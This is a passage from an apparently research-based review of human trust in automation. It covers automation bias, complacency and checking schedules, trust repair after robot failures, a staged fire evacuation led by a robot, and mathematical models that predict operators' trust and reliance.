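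The disbelievers acted on their distrust. They followed the detector without looking at the photographs on 18% of trials, compared with about 40% for the other groups. The extra checking lowered their scores on the joystick task, and they averaged 963 out of 1,500 points in total, compared with 1,082 for the largest group. Their scores for detecting threats were slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Although the detector was poor, their level of distrust did not improve their total score under this scoring system. It might have if missed threats had carried a larger penalty.

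The participants had also filled in a survey covering 28 personal characteristics, and the three groups differed on seven of them. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (having wide interests and imagination) and "masculinity", a measure of belief in distinct gender roles. Chance alone would probably produce only one or two differences in 28 comparisons. But none of the seven would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and 14 oscillators are too few to support firm conclusions about their personalities.

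Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to predict which group each person belonged to, and were right 70% of the time. Always guessing the largest group would do about as well overall, since it made up 70% of the participants. The prediction did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that guess would miss, but it was not accurate enough for employers to screen operators with any confidence. Low expectations are at least a plausible cause of disbelief, and Lee also found that operators' leanings towards manual or automatic control matched their general attitudes to automation.

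### Can trust be repaired, and should it be?

Trust repair is anything done to restore trust after a failure. Sometimes this means fixing the machine, but many experiments test only what the machine says. In one, run by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes (World Economic Forum, 2023). After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes. Denials worked least well, and the other three had similar effects.

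That result is reassuring, because when a robot keeps failing after promising to improve, people have good evidence that its promises are worthless and should trust it less. If apologies restored trust every time, that would be a serious safety problem.

A single apology can restore some trust without the machine doing anything to earn it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot delivered materials in one and counted bricks in a storage area in the other. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

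Most of that recovery came from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, which makes sense because an apology is a form of communication. But ratings of its competence also partly recovered, even though looking sad does not improve a robot's ability to count bricks. Naderi and colleagues report that people in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery, though dividing 30 people by age leaves very small groups.

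In Guo's experiment, trust in the robot returned to its starting level after it made a mistake, apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to do better. Trust in the human guide, who did the same, rose again but did not fully recover. The guides made no deliberate mistake in the final round, so some of the recovery may reflect good performance rather than the apology. Any trust regained that way was deserved, although one good round is little evidence. People remained less willing to rely on the robot than on the person, and this gap widened again in the recovery phase.

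The timing of a machine's apology may matter as much as its content. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested this with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation, where a robot that had already made a mistake offered to guide them. Apologies and promises did not restore trust when the robot gave them straight after the mistake, but they could when it waited until it asked people to follow it again. Undeserved trust is most dangerous at that point, because someone who believes the promise may follow an unreliable robot through a burning building.

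Showing people that a system has improved gives them a better reason to trust it. Berger and colleagues found that people relied less on an algorithm after becoming familiar with its errors, but that showing people that it could learn offset this decline. For the leak detector, this would mean replacing the sensor that fails in the rain, testing the detector on several wet nights and showing the operator the results, including any remaining false alarms.

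## Why do operators keep relying on automation that is wrong?

A failure can lower an operator's trust only if the operator notices it. Many failures go unnoticed, and people sometimes follow a machine even when accurate instruments in front of them show that it is wrong. An operator who misses a problem because the aid did not flag it makes an omission error, such as ignoring a leaking pipe at the gas plant because the detector is silent. One who follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, makes a commission error, such as shutting the plant down on a false alert when a dependable pressure gauge reads normal.

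### What an aid gains and what it costs

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a decision aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

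Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

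According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid did better than people with it. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but the averages in the NASA report show the opposite overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no announcement (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
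| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, which probably explains their perfect score in the third row.)

Students using the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake elsewhere.

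The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Lowering their opinion of the aid further therefore seems unlikely to reduce their overreliance. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

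### Experts, teams and instructions

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside each of the aid's instructions. Some students were told that they must check every instruction, while others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

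None of this reduced omission errors. Only the lesson about the errors clearly reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary instructions to 2.59. Students who had the lesson still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

The second crew member may have failed to help because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. People may also make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

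Professionals make these errors too, not just students in a laboratory, who might not care enough to avoid them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Skitka also mentions a companion study at NASA in which automation bias persisted among pilots working in pairs. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit that conclusion, though they show that the right lesson can reduce one of its two errors.

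### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey explain that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. The students drifted off target within seconds if they neglected the joystick, but neglecting a gauge that the aid was monitoring usually had no consequences, so they had little reason to keep checking it.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

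Attention may also help explain commission errors. According to Skitka, people may act before looking for other evidence, or they may see the evidence but give it less weight than the aid's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. A reminder to look would help only people who act before looking.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

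Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that missing a fault does not prove that an operator was complacent. An operator with other work to do cannot watch one machine all the time, and even the best schedule of checks leaves gaps. The operator is complacent only if they check less often than that schedule requires. Moray and Inagaki say that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly worry that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to retrain people when the cause lies elsewhere.

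Suppose the leak detector freezes at random, about once every 400 hours, and stays silent until someone notices. While it is frozen, undetected leaks cost the plant an average of $400 an hour. The operator can test the detector at any time, but each test takes $2 worth of time away from other work.

| Time between tests | Cost of testing, per hour | Average loss from freezes, per hour | Total per hour |
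|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $4.00 | $0.25 | $4.25 |
| 2 hours | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 8 hours | $0.25 | $4.00 | $4.25 |

With tests every two hours, a freeze lasts one hour on average before the operator finds it. That costs $400 per freeze, or $1 for each of the 400 hours between freezes. In general, if a test costs *c*, the machine fails *r* times an hour and an unnoticed failure costs *L* an hour, the cheapest interval between tests is

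√(2*c* / *rL*).

Here that comes to one check every two hours. An operator who keeps perfectly to this schedule will find only one freeze in eight within 15 minutes, so an experimenter who allowed 15 minutes would record a failure rate of 88% and might call the operator complacent. An operator who checked every eight hours really would be complacent, but the experimenter could not tell the two operators apart without recording when they checked.

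*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used data from an earlier flight simulation to compare people's checking with the best strategy. People using constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than that strategy required. But their checking became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

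The objection is harder to apply to Skitka's students. If they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better than the students without an aid, but there was no significant difference between the groups. They also had accurate instruments for checking every instruction, though looking at them took time.

### What happens when the operator has to take over

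Even an operator who notices a failure in time may be unable to deal with it. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking control when it fails.

Taking control requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Taking over after a failure is also harder than normal operation, because something is wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that chance.

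Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, someone who has only been watching must act without that preparation. People who are not controlling a process themselves are slower to understand what has gone wrong and less able to correct it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. French researchers quoted by Aerossurance suspect that mind-wandering contributes to it, but say that nobody has yet shown a causal link.

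Monitoring automation is difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* likewise argues that nobody can maintain perfect vigilance. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without thinking about what they mean.

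Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults. She advised against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

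Her paper is mainly an argument supported by a few studies, and it does not measure how quickly skills fade. The rate probably varies with the task, and it is important for pilots who rarely fly by hand and doctors who rarely read a scan unaided.

### Following a robot through smoke

People may also follow a machine they have just seen fail. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in a staged fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

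The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which had exit signs. In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller studies of other failures. In some, the robot stopped moving before the fire and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it made obvious mistakes during the fire, such as pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned its directions only when it made mistakes during the fire, and even then some followed it. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited and three used the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot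 in a Burning Building?* (2016).

The result surprised the researchers who ran the staged fire. Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* reports that in their earlier experiments, a single mistake by a robot could cause a large loss of trust. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* describes other explanations they offered. The volunteers may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

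Following the robot may also have been more reasonable than it looks. A wrong turn on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence about whether a robot has information on a fire's location, and a building's emergency robot might well have it. Some volunteers may have trusted the robot less after the wrong turn but still thought it the best guide available. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so we cannot tell from their choices whether their trust fell.

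People in a laboratory emergency may panic and hurt themselves if the danger is convincing, and may behave as they would in any other experiment if it isn't. Virtual reality removes the physical risk, and *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people behaved much as they had in a staged physical evacuation, with similar exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot. This is good evidence that virtual reality can replace artificial smoke, but people in both settings knew they were taking part in research. The staged fire shows that people can still follow a machine after a recent failure, but it cannot show how many would do so in a real fire.

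### Why better systems can be harder to supervise

Suppose engineers improve the leak detector so that it freezes once every 6,400 hours instead of every 400. The cheapest schedule is now to test it every eight hours instead of every two. The plant is safer, because the detector spends a quarter as much time frozen. But the operator now takes an average of four hours to find each freeze, instead of one.

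The operator also has much less chance to learn. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year used to encounter about five freezes a year and will now encounter one about every three years. They can't infer much from a year without a freeze, since a detector that froze four times as often would have a 29% chance of running for a year without one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because people so rarely have to intervene.

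In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. Yet they gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. As with Skitka's students, people can undervalue a machine's advice and still neglect the work that would reveal its mistakes. The paper's preferred policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. That saves people from checking cases where they would add little, but it also means nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

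## How do mathematical models predict changes in trust?

An operator's trust after a failure depends on how much they trusted the system beforehand, how bad the failure was and what has happened since. A mathematical model combines these influences in an equation to predict the operator's next trust rating. If the prediction is accurate enough, a supervisor could see trust falling before the operator switches the system off, without interrupting work for a questionnaire.

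### Trust that carries over

Lee and Moray built an early model of this kind from their experiments with the simulated juice plant. In the notation of Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the operator's trust after trial *t* is

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T*(*t*), *T*(*t* − 1) | Trust after this trial and after the previous one |
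| *P*(*t*), *P*(*t* − 1) | The plant's performance in each trial: total output divided by total input |
| *F*(*t*), *F*(*t* − 1) | The occurrence of a fault in each trial |
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | How strongly performance and faults affect trust (*A*₂ is negative if faults lower trust) |
| φ₁ | How much of the previous trial's trust carries over |
| φ₂, φ₃ | How much the previous trial's performance and faults still count |
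| *a*(*t*) | Random variation |

Suppose φ₁ is 0.5, φ₃ is zero, and a fault lowers trust by 2 points in each trial where it occurs but does not affect output. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below normal in that trial, 1 point below in the next and half a point below in the one after. If the fault persists, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and levels off at 4. Trust in the plant changed in much the same way.

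Because the effects add up, a fault lowers trust by the same number of points whether it is the operator's first or fiftieth. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a simple sum or test whether it is. They also point out that the equation needs measures of performance and faults that suit the juice plant. Output divided by input, for example, is not a meaningful measure of a leak detector's performance.

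Akash and colleagues later gave trust a longer memory. In their model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also describe, three things pull on trust at once:

change in trust = α₁(experience − trust) + α₂(past trust − trust) + α₃(expectation − trust)

"Past trust" is an average of the operator's earlier trust that gives more weight to recent levels, and "expectation" is a fixed bias the operator brings to the task. The α's set how strongly each factor affects trust. After one bad night, an operator with years of good experience would therefore regain trust faster than a newcomer whose trust had fallen to the same level. But the model needs people to state whether they trust the system, so it cannot make predictions from their behaviour alone.

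### When does the operator switch to manual?

Operators who distrust an automatic controller may distrust their own skill even more, so a forecast of use has to cover both. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, adapted a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to act on. Leaving out random noise, their equations are:

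new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × perceived capability of the automation

new self-confidence = (1 − *s*) × old self-confidence + *s* × perceived capability of manual control

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

The updating rate *s* runs from 0, where new evidence has no effect, to 1, where only the latest belief counts.

Suppose Mara's trust in a pump controller is 0.8 and her self-confidence stays at 0.6. A fault in the controller lowers her estimate of its capability to 0.3, and *s* is 0.2.

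| Step | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.556 | −0.044 |

If Mara switches to manual control as soon as her self-confidence exceeds her trust, she does so at the third step. Gao and Lee add a threshold, so that a small difference does not make her switch. A threshold of 0.27 fit their data well. With that value, Mara would switch only when her trust fell below 0.33, which would take 13 steps. With a threshold of 0.3 or more, she would never switch, because her trust cannot fall below the 0.3 she perceives.

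The threshold was essential to the model. Real operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode, while simulated operators with no threshold kept switching between the two modes. Removing the threshold reduced the share of variation that the model explained to 6%.

What happens after Mara switches depends on whether she can still see how the automation is doing. When the automation's capability is visible, the model moves the operator's belief towards it. When it is hidden, the belief drifts back to where it started:

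new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *b*₀

Oddly, this means Mara can start using the controller again without learning anything new about it. Suppose that her initial belief was 0.8, that *b*₀ is 50, as in Gao and Lee's simulations, and that there is no threshold. Her trust keeps falling for about nine steps after she turns the controller off, to 0.39, and then rises. About 50 steps after she turned it off, her trust passes her self-confidence and she turns it back on, even if nobody has repaired it.

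People may well behave like this, either forgetting the fault or assuming that someone has fixed it. But the experiment Gao and Lee used could hardly test the idea, because every trial began under automatic control. They therefore treated the automation as always visible, and *b*₀ affected only beliefs about manual control. In a separate simulation with hidden automation, operators were slower to return to it after a repair. Gao and Lee suggest that this may be why trust failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's plant, while people in other experiments went back to the automation without delay.

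To test the model, Gao and Lee compared 100 simulated operators with 24 real ones in a later version of the juice plant. The simulations accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control, depending on the condition. Because Gao and Lee had chosen some of the settings to fit the same data, the result shows that the model can describe what operators did, which is easier than predicting it.

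The fit also reveals little about how slowly trust moves. Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5, a value that had suited Lee and Moray's data. In one condition, raising it to 1, so that trust had no memory of its own, lowered the fit only from 79% to 77%. (Beliefs about capability still changed gradually in that version.)

Lee ran a better test of whether such a model applies in new situations. In a further experiment with different fault conditions, the time-series model combining trust and self-confidence still described operators' use of the controllers.

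### Inferring trust from what the operator does

An operator who keeps taking over from a robot probably has low trust in it, even if the operator never fills in a trust rating. Xu and Dudek (2015) built the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which uses these takeovers as evidence. It treats trust as a hidden quantity and keeps a running estimate of it, including how uncertain the estimate is.

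Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out its structure. At each step, the robot's performance gives a first estimate:

expected trust = previous trust + constant + *w*₁ × performance + *w*₂ × change in performance

The model then revises this estimate using the operator's actions and reports. The operator may have intervened, reported that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, or given a trust rating, which the model treats as a measurement with some error. If the operator reports nothing at a step, the model can still estimate trust from performance and interventions.

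The chance of an intervention depends on how high trust is, how much it has just changed and whether the task has changed. Including task changes is sensible because a supervisor may take over to point the robot at a new target rather than out of distrust.

As a simplified example, suppose trust is either high or low, with equal probability at first. Operators intervene in 10% of steps when their trust is high and 40% when it is low. An intervention raises the probability of low trust from 50% to 80%, because four in five interventions occur when trust is low. A step in which the operator leaves the robot alone lowers it only to 40%, so one intervention is stronger evidence about trust than one step without an intervention.

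Xu and Dudek tested the model with data from a laboratory simulation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that it accurately predicted behaviour that depended on trust, but note that neither the model nor the experiment included risk. That could be a serious gap, because an operator might let a drone wander over an empty field but take over at once above a crowd, even with the same level of trust in it.

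### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted a model in which trust settles down with experience. They represent trust with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α is the operator's accumulated good experience and β the accumulated bad experience, and both start at values that reflect the operator's initial attitude. Predicted trust is the average of the curve:

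trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and a failure adds a weight *w*𝒻 to β. Suppose α is 100, β is 50, *w*ₛ is 20 and *w*𝒻 is 50. Trust starts at 100/150, or 0.67. A success raises it to 120/170, or 0.71, while a failure lowers it to 100/200, or 0.50. (Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues misprint this rule, adding the failure weight after a success. In that version failures would have no effect on trust.)

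Writing *D* for α + β, subtracting the old trust from the new gives the size of each change:

rise after a success = *w*ₛβ / [*D*(*D* + *w*ₛ)]

fall after a failure = *w*𝒻α / [*D*(*D* + *w*𝒻)]

*D* grows with every trial, so each new event changes trust less. After 90 successes and 10 failures, α is 1,900 and β is 550. Another failure lowers trust from 0.78 to 0.76, about a tenth of the drop that a failure on the first trial would have caused.

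Over many trials the starting values stop mattering. If the system's reliability is *r*, good experience grows by an average of *rw*ₛ per trial and bad experience by (1 − *r*)*w*𝒻, so trust settles at

*rw*ₛ / [*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*𝒻].

| Reliability | Trust if successes and failures have equal weight | Trust if failures weigh 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
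| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The equal-weight column describes someone who judges a system by its proportion of successes. Their trust ends up calibrated, even though each failure changes it more than each success. Giving failures extra weight produces lasting under-trust. This assumes that a trust rating of 0.78 means the same as a reliability of 78%, which may not be true.

Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most of their participants. If initial attitudes no longer affected the final ratings in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, the formula implies that failures weighed roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes.

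The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, as Guo and Yang acknowledge, so the model predicts trust poorly when a system breaks down. For the operator who has seen 90 successes and 10 failures, the model predicts that trust would fall to 0.50 only after 27 consecutive failures. Most operators would surely give up on the system sooner.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who had each completed 100 trials of looking for threats in images from four simulated drones. They estimated each person's starting values and weights from the other 38 people's data, plus that person's own ratings for the first 10 trials and for one in every 10 after that. They then measured the gap between predicted and reported trust on a scale from 0 to 1, using the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

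| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 |

The differences were statistically significant, but Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural inputs from the rival models so that all three used the drones' performance history. OPTIMo therefore lost its distinguishing input, the supervisor's interventions. The comparison supports Guo and Yang's method of estimating trust from performance, but it does not show which complete model would work best for a supervisor who can take over.

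The accuracy also depended on people continuing to report their trust. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Collecting more ratings at the start helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 after five rated trials to 0.068 after 40. Designers would therefore still need to give operators an occasional questionnaire.

*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the model to include what operators hear about a system from colleagues. If Mara's trust in the leak detector is 0.5, Tom tells her that his is 0.9, and her trust in Tom is 0.8, then Tom's opinion adds an amount proportional to 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32 to her good experience. If his trust in the detector were lower than hers, his opinion would add to her bad experience instead.

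Guo and colleagues tested whether a model matches people's trust ratings more closely when it includes second-hand experience. Thirty people worked in pairs, each using one of two drones at a time and telling their partner how much they trusted it. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Including second-hand experience reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers fitted the model to the same ratings they used to judge it, and the fuller version had two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone. Participants had also just seen their partner's rating when they gave their own, so it may have influenced them more than informal talk between colleagues would.

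### Do operators fall into types?

The Beta model predicted trust much more accurately for some people than for others. Guo and Yang grouped their 39 participants by the model's prediction error and their average trust, which produced "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout. Chung and Yang later looked for the same three groups in a larger sample.

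The disbelievers are easy to recognise without a model. The oscillators are partly a product of the method, since one of the two measures used to identify them was the model's prediction error. Some oscillators may have been reacting to things the model leaves out, such as whether a mistake lost them points.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found a different set of types. They recruited 51 people to supervise a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. A wider formation searched faster but was less likely to confirm what it found, and participants could change the width at any time. They also did subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report.

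Their model has the form

new trust = *A* × old trust + *B* × performance + *G*

with one set of values for good performance and another for bad. Performance counted as good when the robots' recent rate of finding survivors exceeded a benchmark based on the search so far. *A* controls how long trust persists, *B* how strongly it responds to performance, and *G* is a constant. Extra rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

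Williams and colleagues estimated these values for each person and sorted people by their two values of *A*:

| Type | Share of participants | *A* implies that trust is |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Roughly as quick to rise as to fall |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose and slow to gain |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain and slow to lose |

These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, and four people are very few to establish a type. Williams and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other two participants.

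The labels also do not reflect *B*. For the ambivalent group, which was the largest, *B* was 24.2 when performance was bad and 8.9 when it was good, so this group responded much more strongly to bad performance than to good. For the pessimistic group, *B* was negative in both cases, so better performance slightly lowered predicted trust. "Pessimistic" does not describe that pattern well, and the pattern may be an accident of fitting the equation to a small group.

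Types would be useful if a designer could quickly assign a new operator to one instead of estimating a personal model. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. The model for each of the three types had a smaller maximum error than a single model of the whole population. For the pessimistic and optimistic types, the maximum error was also smaller than for models fitted to individuals, probably because the individual models were fitted to quirks of the first session that did not recur.

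Comparing the largest errors is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes, though. The largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of about 50, even if the model is no better for the smaller group. Williams and colleagues also grouped people using their trust reports, so a new operator would have to provide some reports before being assigned to a group. Chung and Yang's survey of personal characteristics was not accurate enough to replace those reports.

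### When operators learn the result a day later

Guo and Yang's model needs the operator to find out immediately whether the system was right. In military work the operator may find out much later, or never. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) built a model for delayed feedback in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, a study from the defence company Thales and the French engineering school IMT Atlantique.

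Fifty-three people looked for soldiers in images over five sessions, with 30 images per session and two days between sessions. For each image, participants decided whether a soldier was present, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start of each session and after every 10 images. The next day, all of them received a ranking. One group also learned how many cases they and the AI had got right, and another saw six cases with the correct answers and the AI's explanations.

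Fer and colleagues used machine learning to predict trust instead of writing an equation for it. They tested six methods, giving each ten pieces of information, including the person's initial trust, the feedback they had received and how often they had disagreed with the AI or followed it. The best method was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It accounted for 65% of the variation in trust ratings not used to train it. Adding running totals to account for earlier sessions raised this to 70%, with a typical error of about 0.66 points.

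Most of that accuracy came from information about the individual, namely their initial trust and participant identification number. The model accounted for only 52% of the variation without initial trust and 61% without the identification number. Leaving out any other single item changed the full model's figure by about two percentage points or less. An identification number can help only if the model has already seen other ratings from the same person, so these results do not show how well the model would predict a new operator's trust.

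The model seems to have learned mainly that some people trust the AI more than others, which is not enough to predict when anyone's trust will change. Fer and colleagues had also removed the first session because trust varied so much in it. That made the remaining ratings easier to predict, but a supervisor would probably most want a forecast during that early period.

### Predicting use in a driving simulator

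A model could also skip the ratings and aim for the decision itself. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predict when a driver will have a car's automation switched on. They track trust, perceived risk and mental workload, and update each in the same way:

new level = *a* × old level + *b* × task complexity + *c*

The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust is above the driver's trust threshold, perceived risk is below their risk threshold, or workload is above their workload threshold. It has 12 numbers to estimate for each driver, three for each of its three equations plus the three thresholds. Jeevanandam and Jain argue that their model can work from about eight minutes of one person's driving, while models like OPTIMo need far more data.

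Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with occasional construction zones and rated the three states when they stopped at intersections. The automation made no mistakes, but the drivers did not know in advance that it would make none. Construction zones still tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk. A model that counted only the automation's successes and failures would not have predicted these changes.

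When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each person's whole drive, it correctly gave the state of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, however, it predicted that they would never switch. That was right 90% of the time for one and all the time for the other two.

They then took the seven drivers the model described well, re-estimated it from the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. It was more than 80% accurate for four drivers and 67%, 41% and 36% accurate for the other three. The last two figures are worse than tossing a coin. The model did predict all three of one driver's takeovers in the second half, which is what an early warning would need to do, but this result comes from a single person.

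### Would "no change" do as well?

None of these studies reports comparing its model with the simple prediction that trust will stay at its last reported level, so we can't tell from them how much the equations improve predictions. Weather forecasters make a similar comparison when they check their models against the forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

A baseline that predicts no change in trust could be hard to beat. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust moved by 1 to 5 points out of 100 on an average trial. The individual models that Williams and colleagues fitted retain 90% to 100% of the previous trust at each step, so they already come close to predicting no change. Guo and Yang's model also predicts smaller and smaller changes as experience accumulates.

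Average error is a misleading measure of how well a model predicts loss of trust, because trust is steady most of the time. Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 in 97 trials out of 100 and drops to 0.4 in the other three. A constant forecast of 0.8 has a root mean square error of 0.069, slightly better than the 0.072 that Guo and Yang achieved, but it predicts none of the drops. A more useful test would count how many large drops a model predicts in advance and how many false alarms it raises.

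Even an accurate trust forecast leaves considerable uncertainty about whether operators will use the automation. Gao and Lee fitted a curve relating their simulated operators' use of automation to the gap between trust and self-confidence. When the two are equal, the curve gives a 61% chance of use. If the trust forecast is wrong by 0.072 in either direction, the true chance could be from 52% to 70%. This range excludes any error in self-confidence, a variable that Guo and Yang's model does not include.

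Abandoning a system also differs from the behaviour in these experiments. Operators in the juice plant and drivers in the simulator switched the automation off temporarily and could easily turn it on again. Nobody permanently silenced an alarm or persuaded a manager to remove the system. Such decisions may build up over months, but Guo and Yang's participants completed only 100 trials in about an hour.

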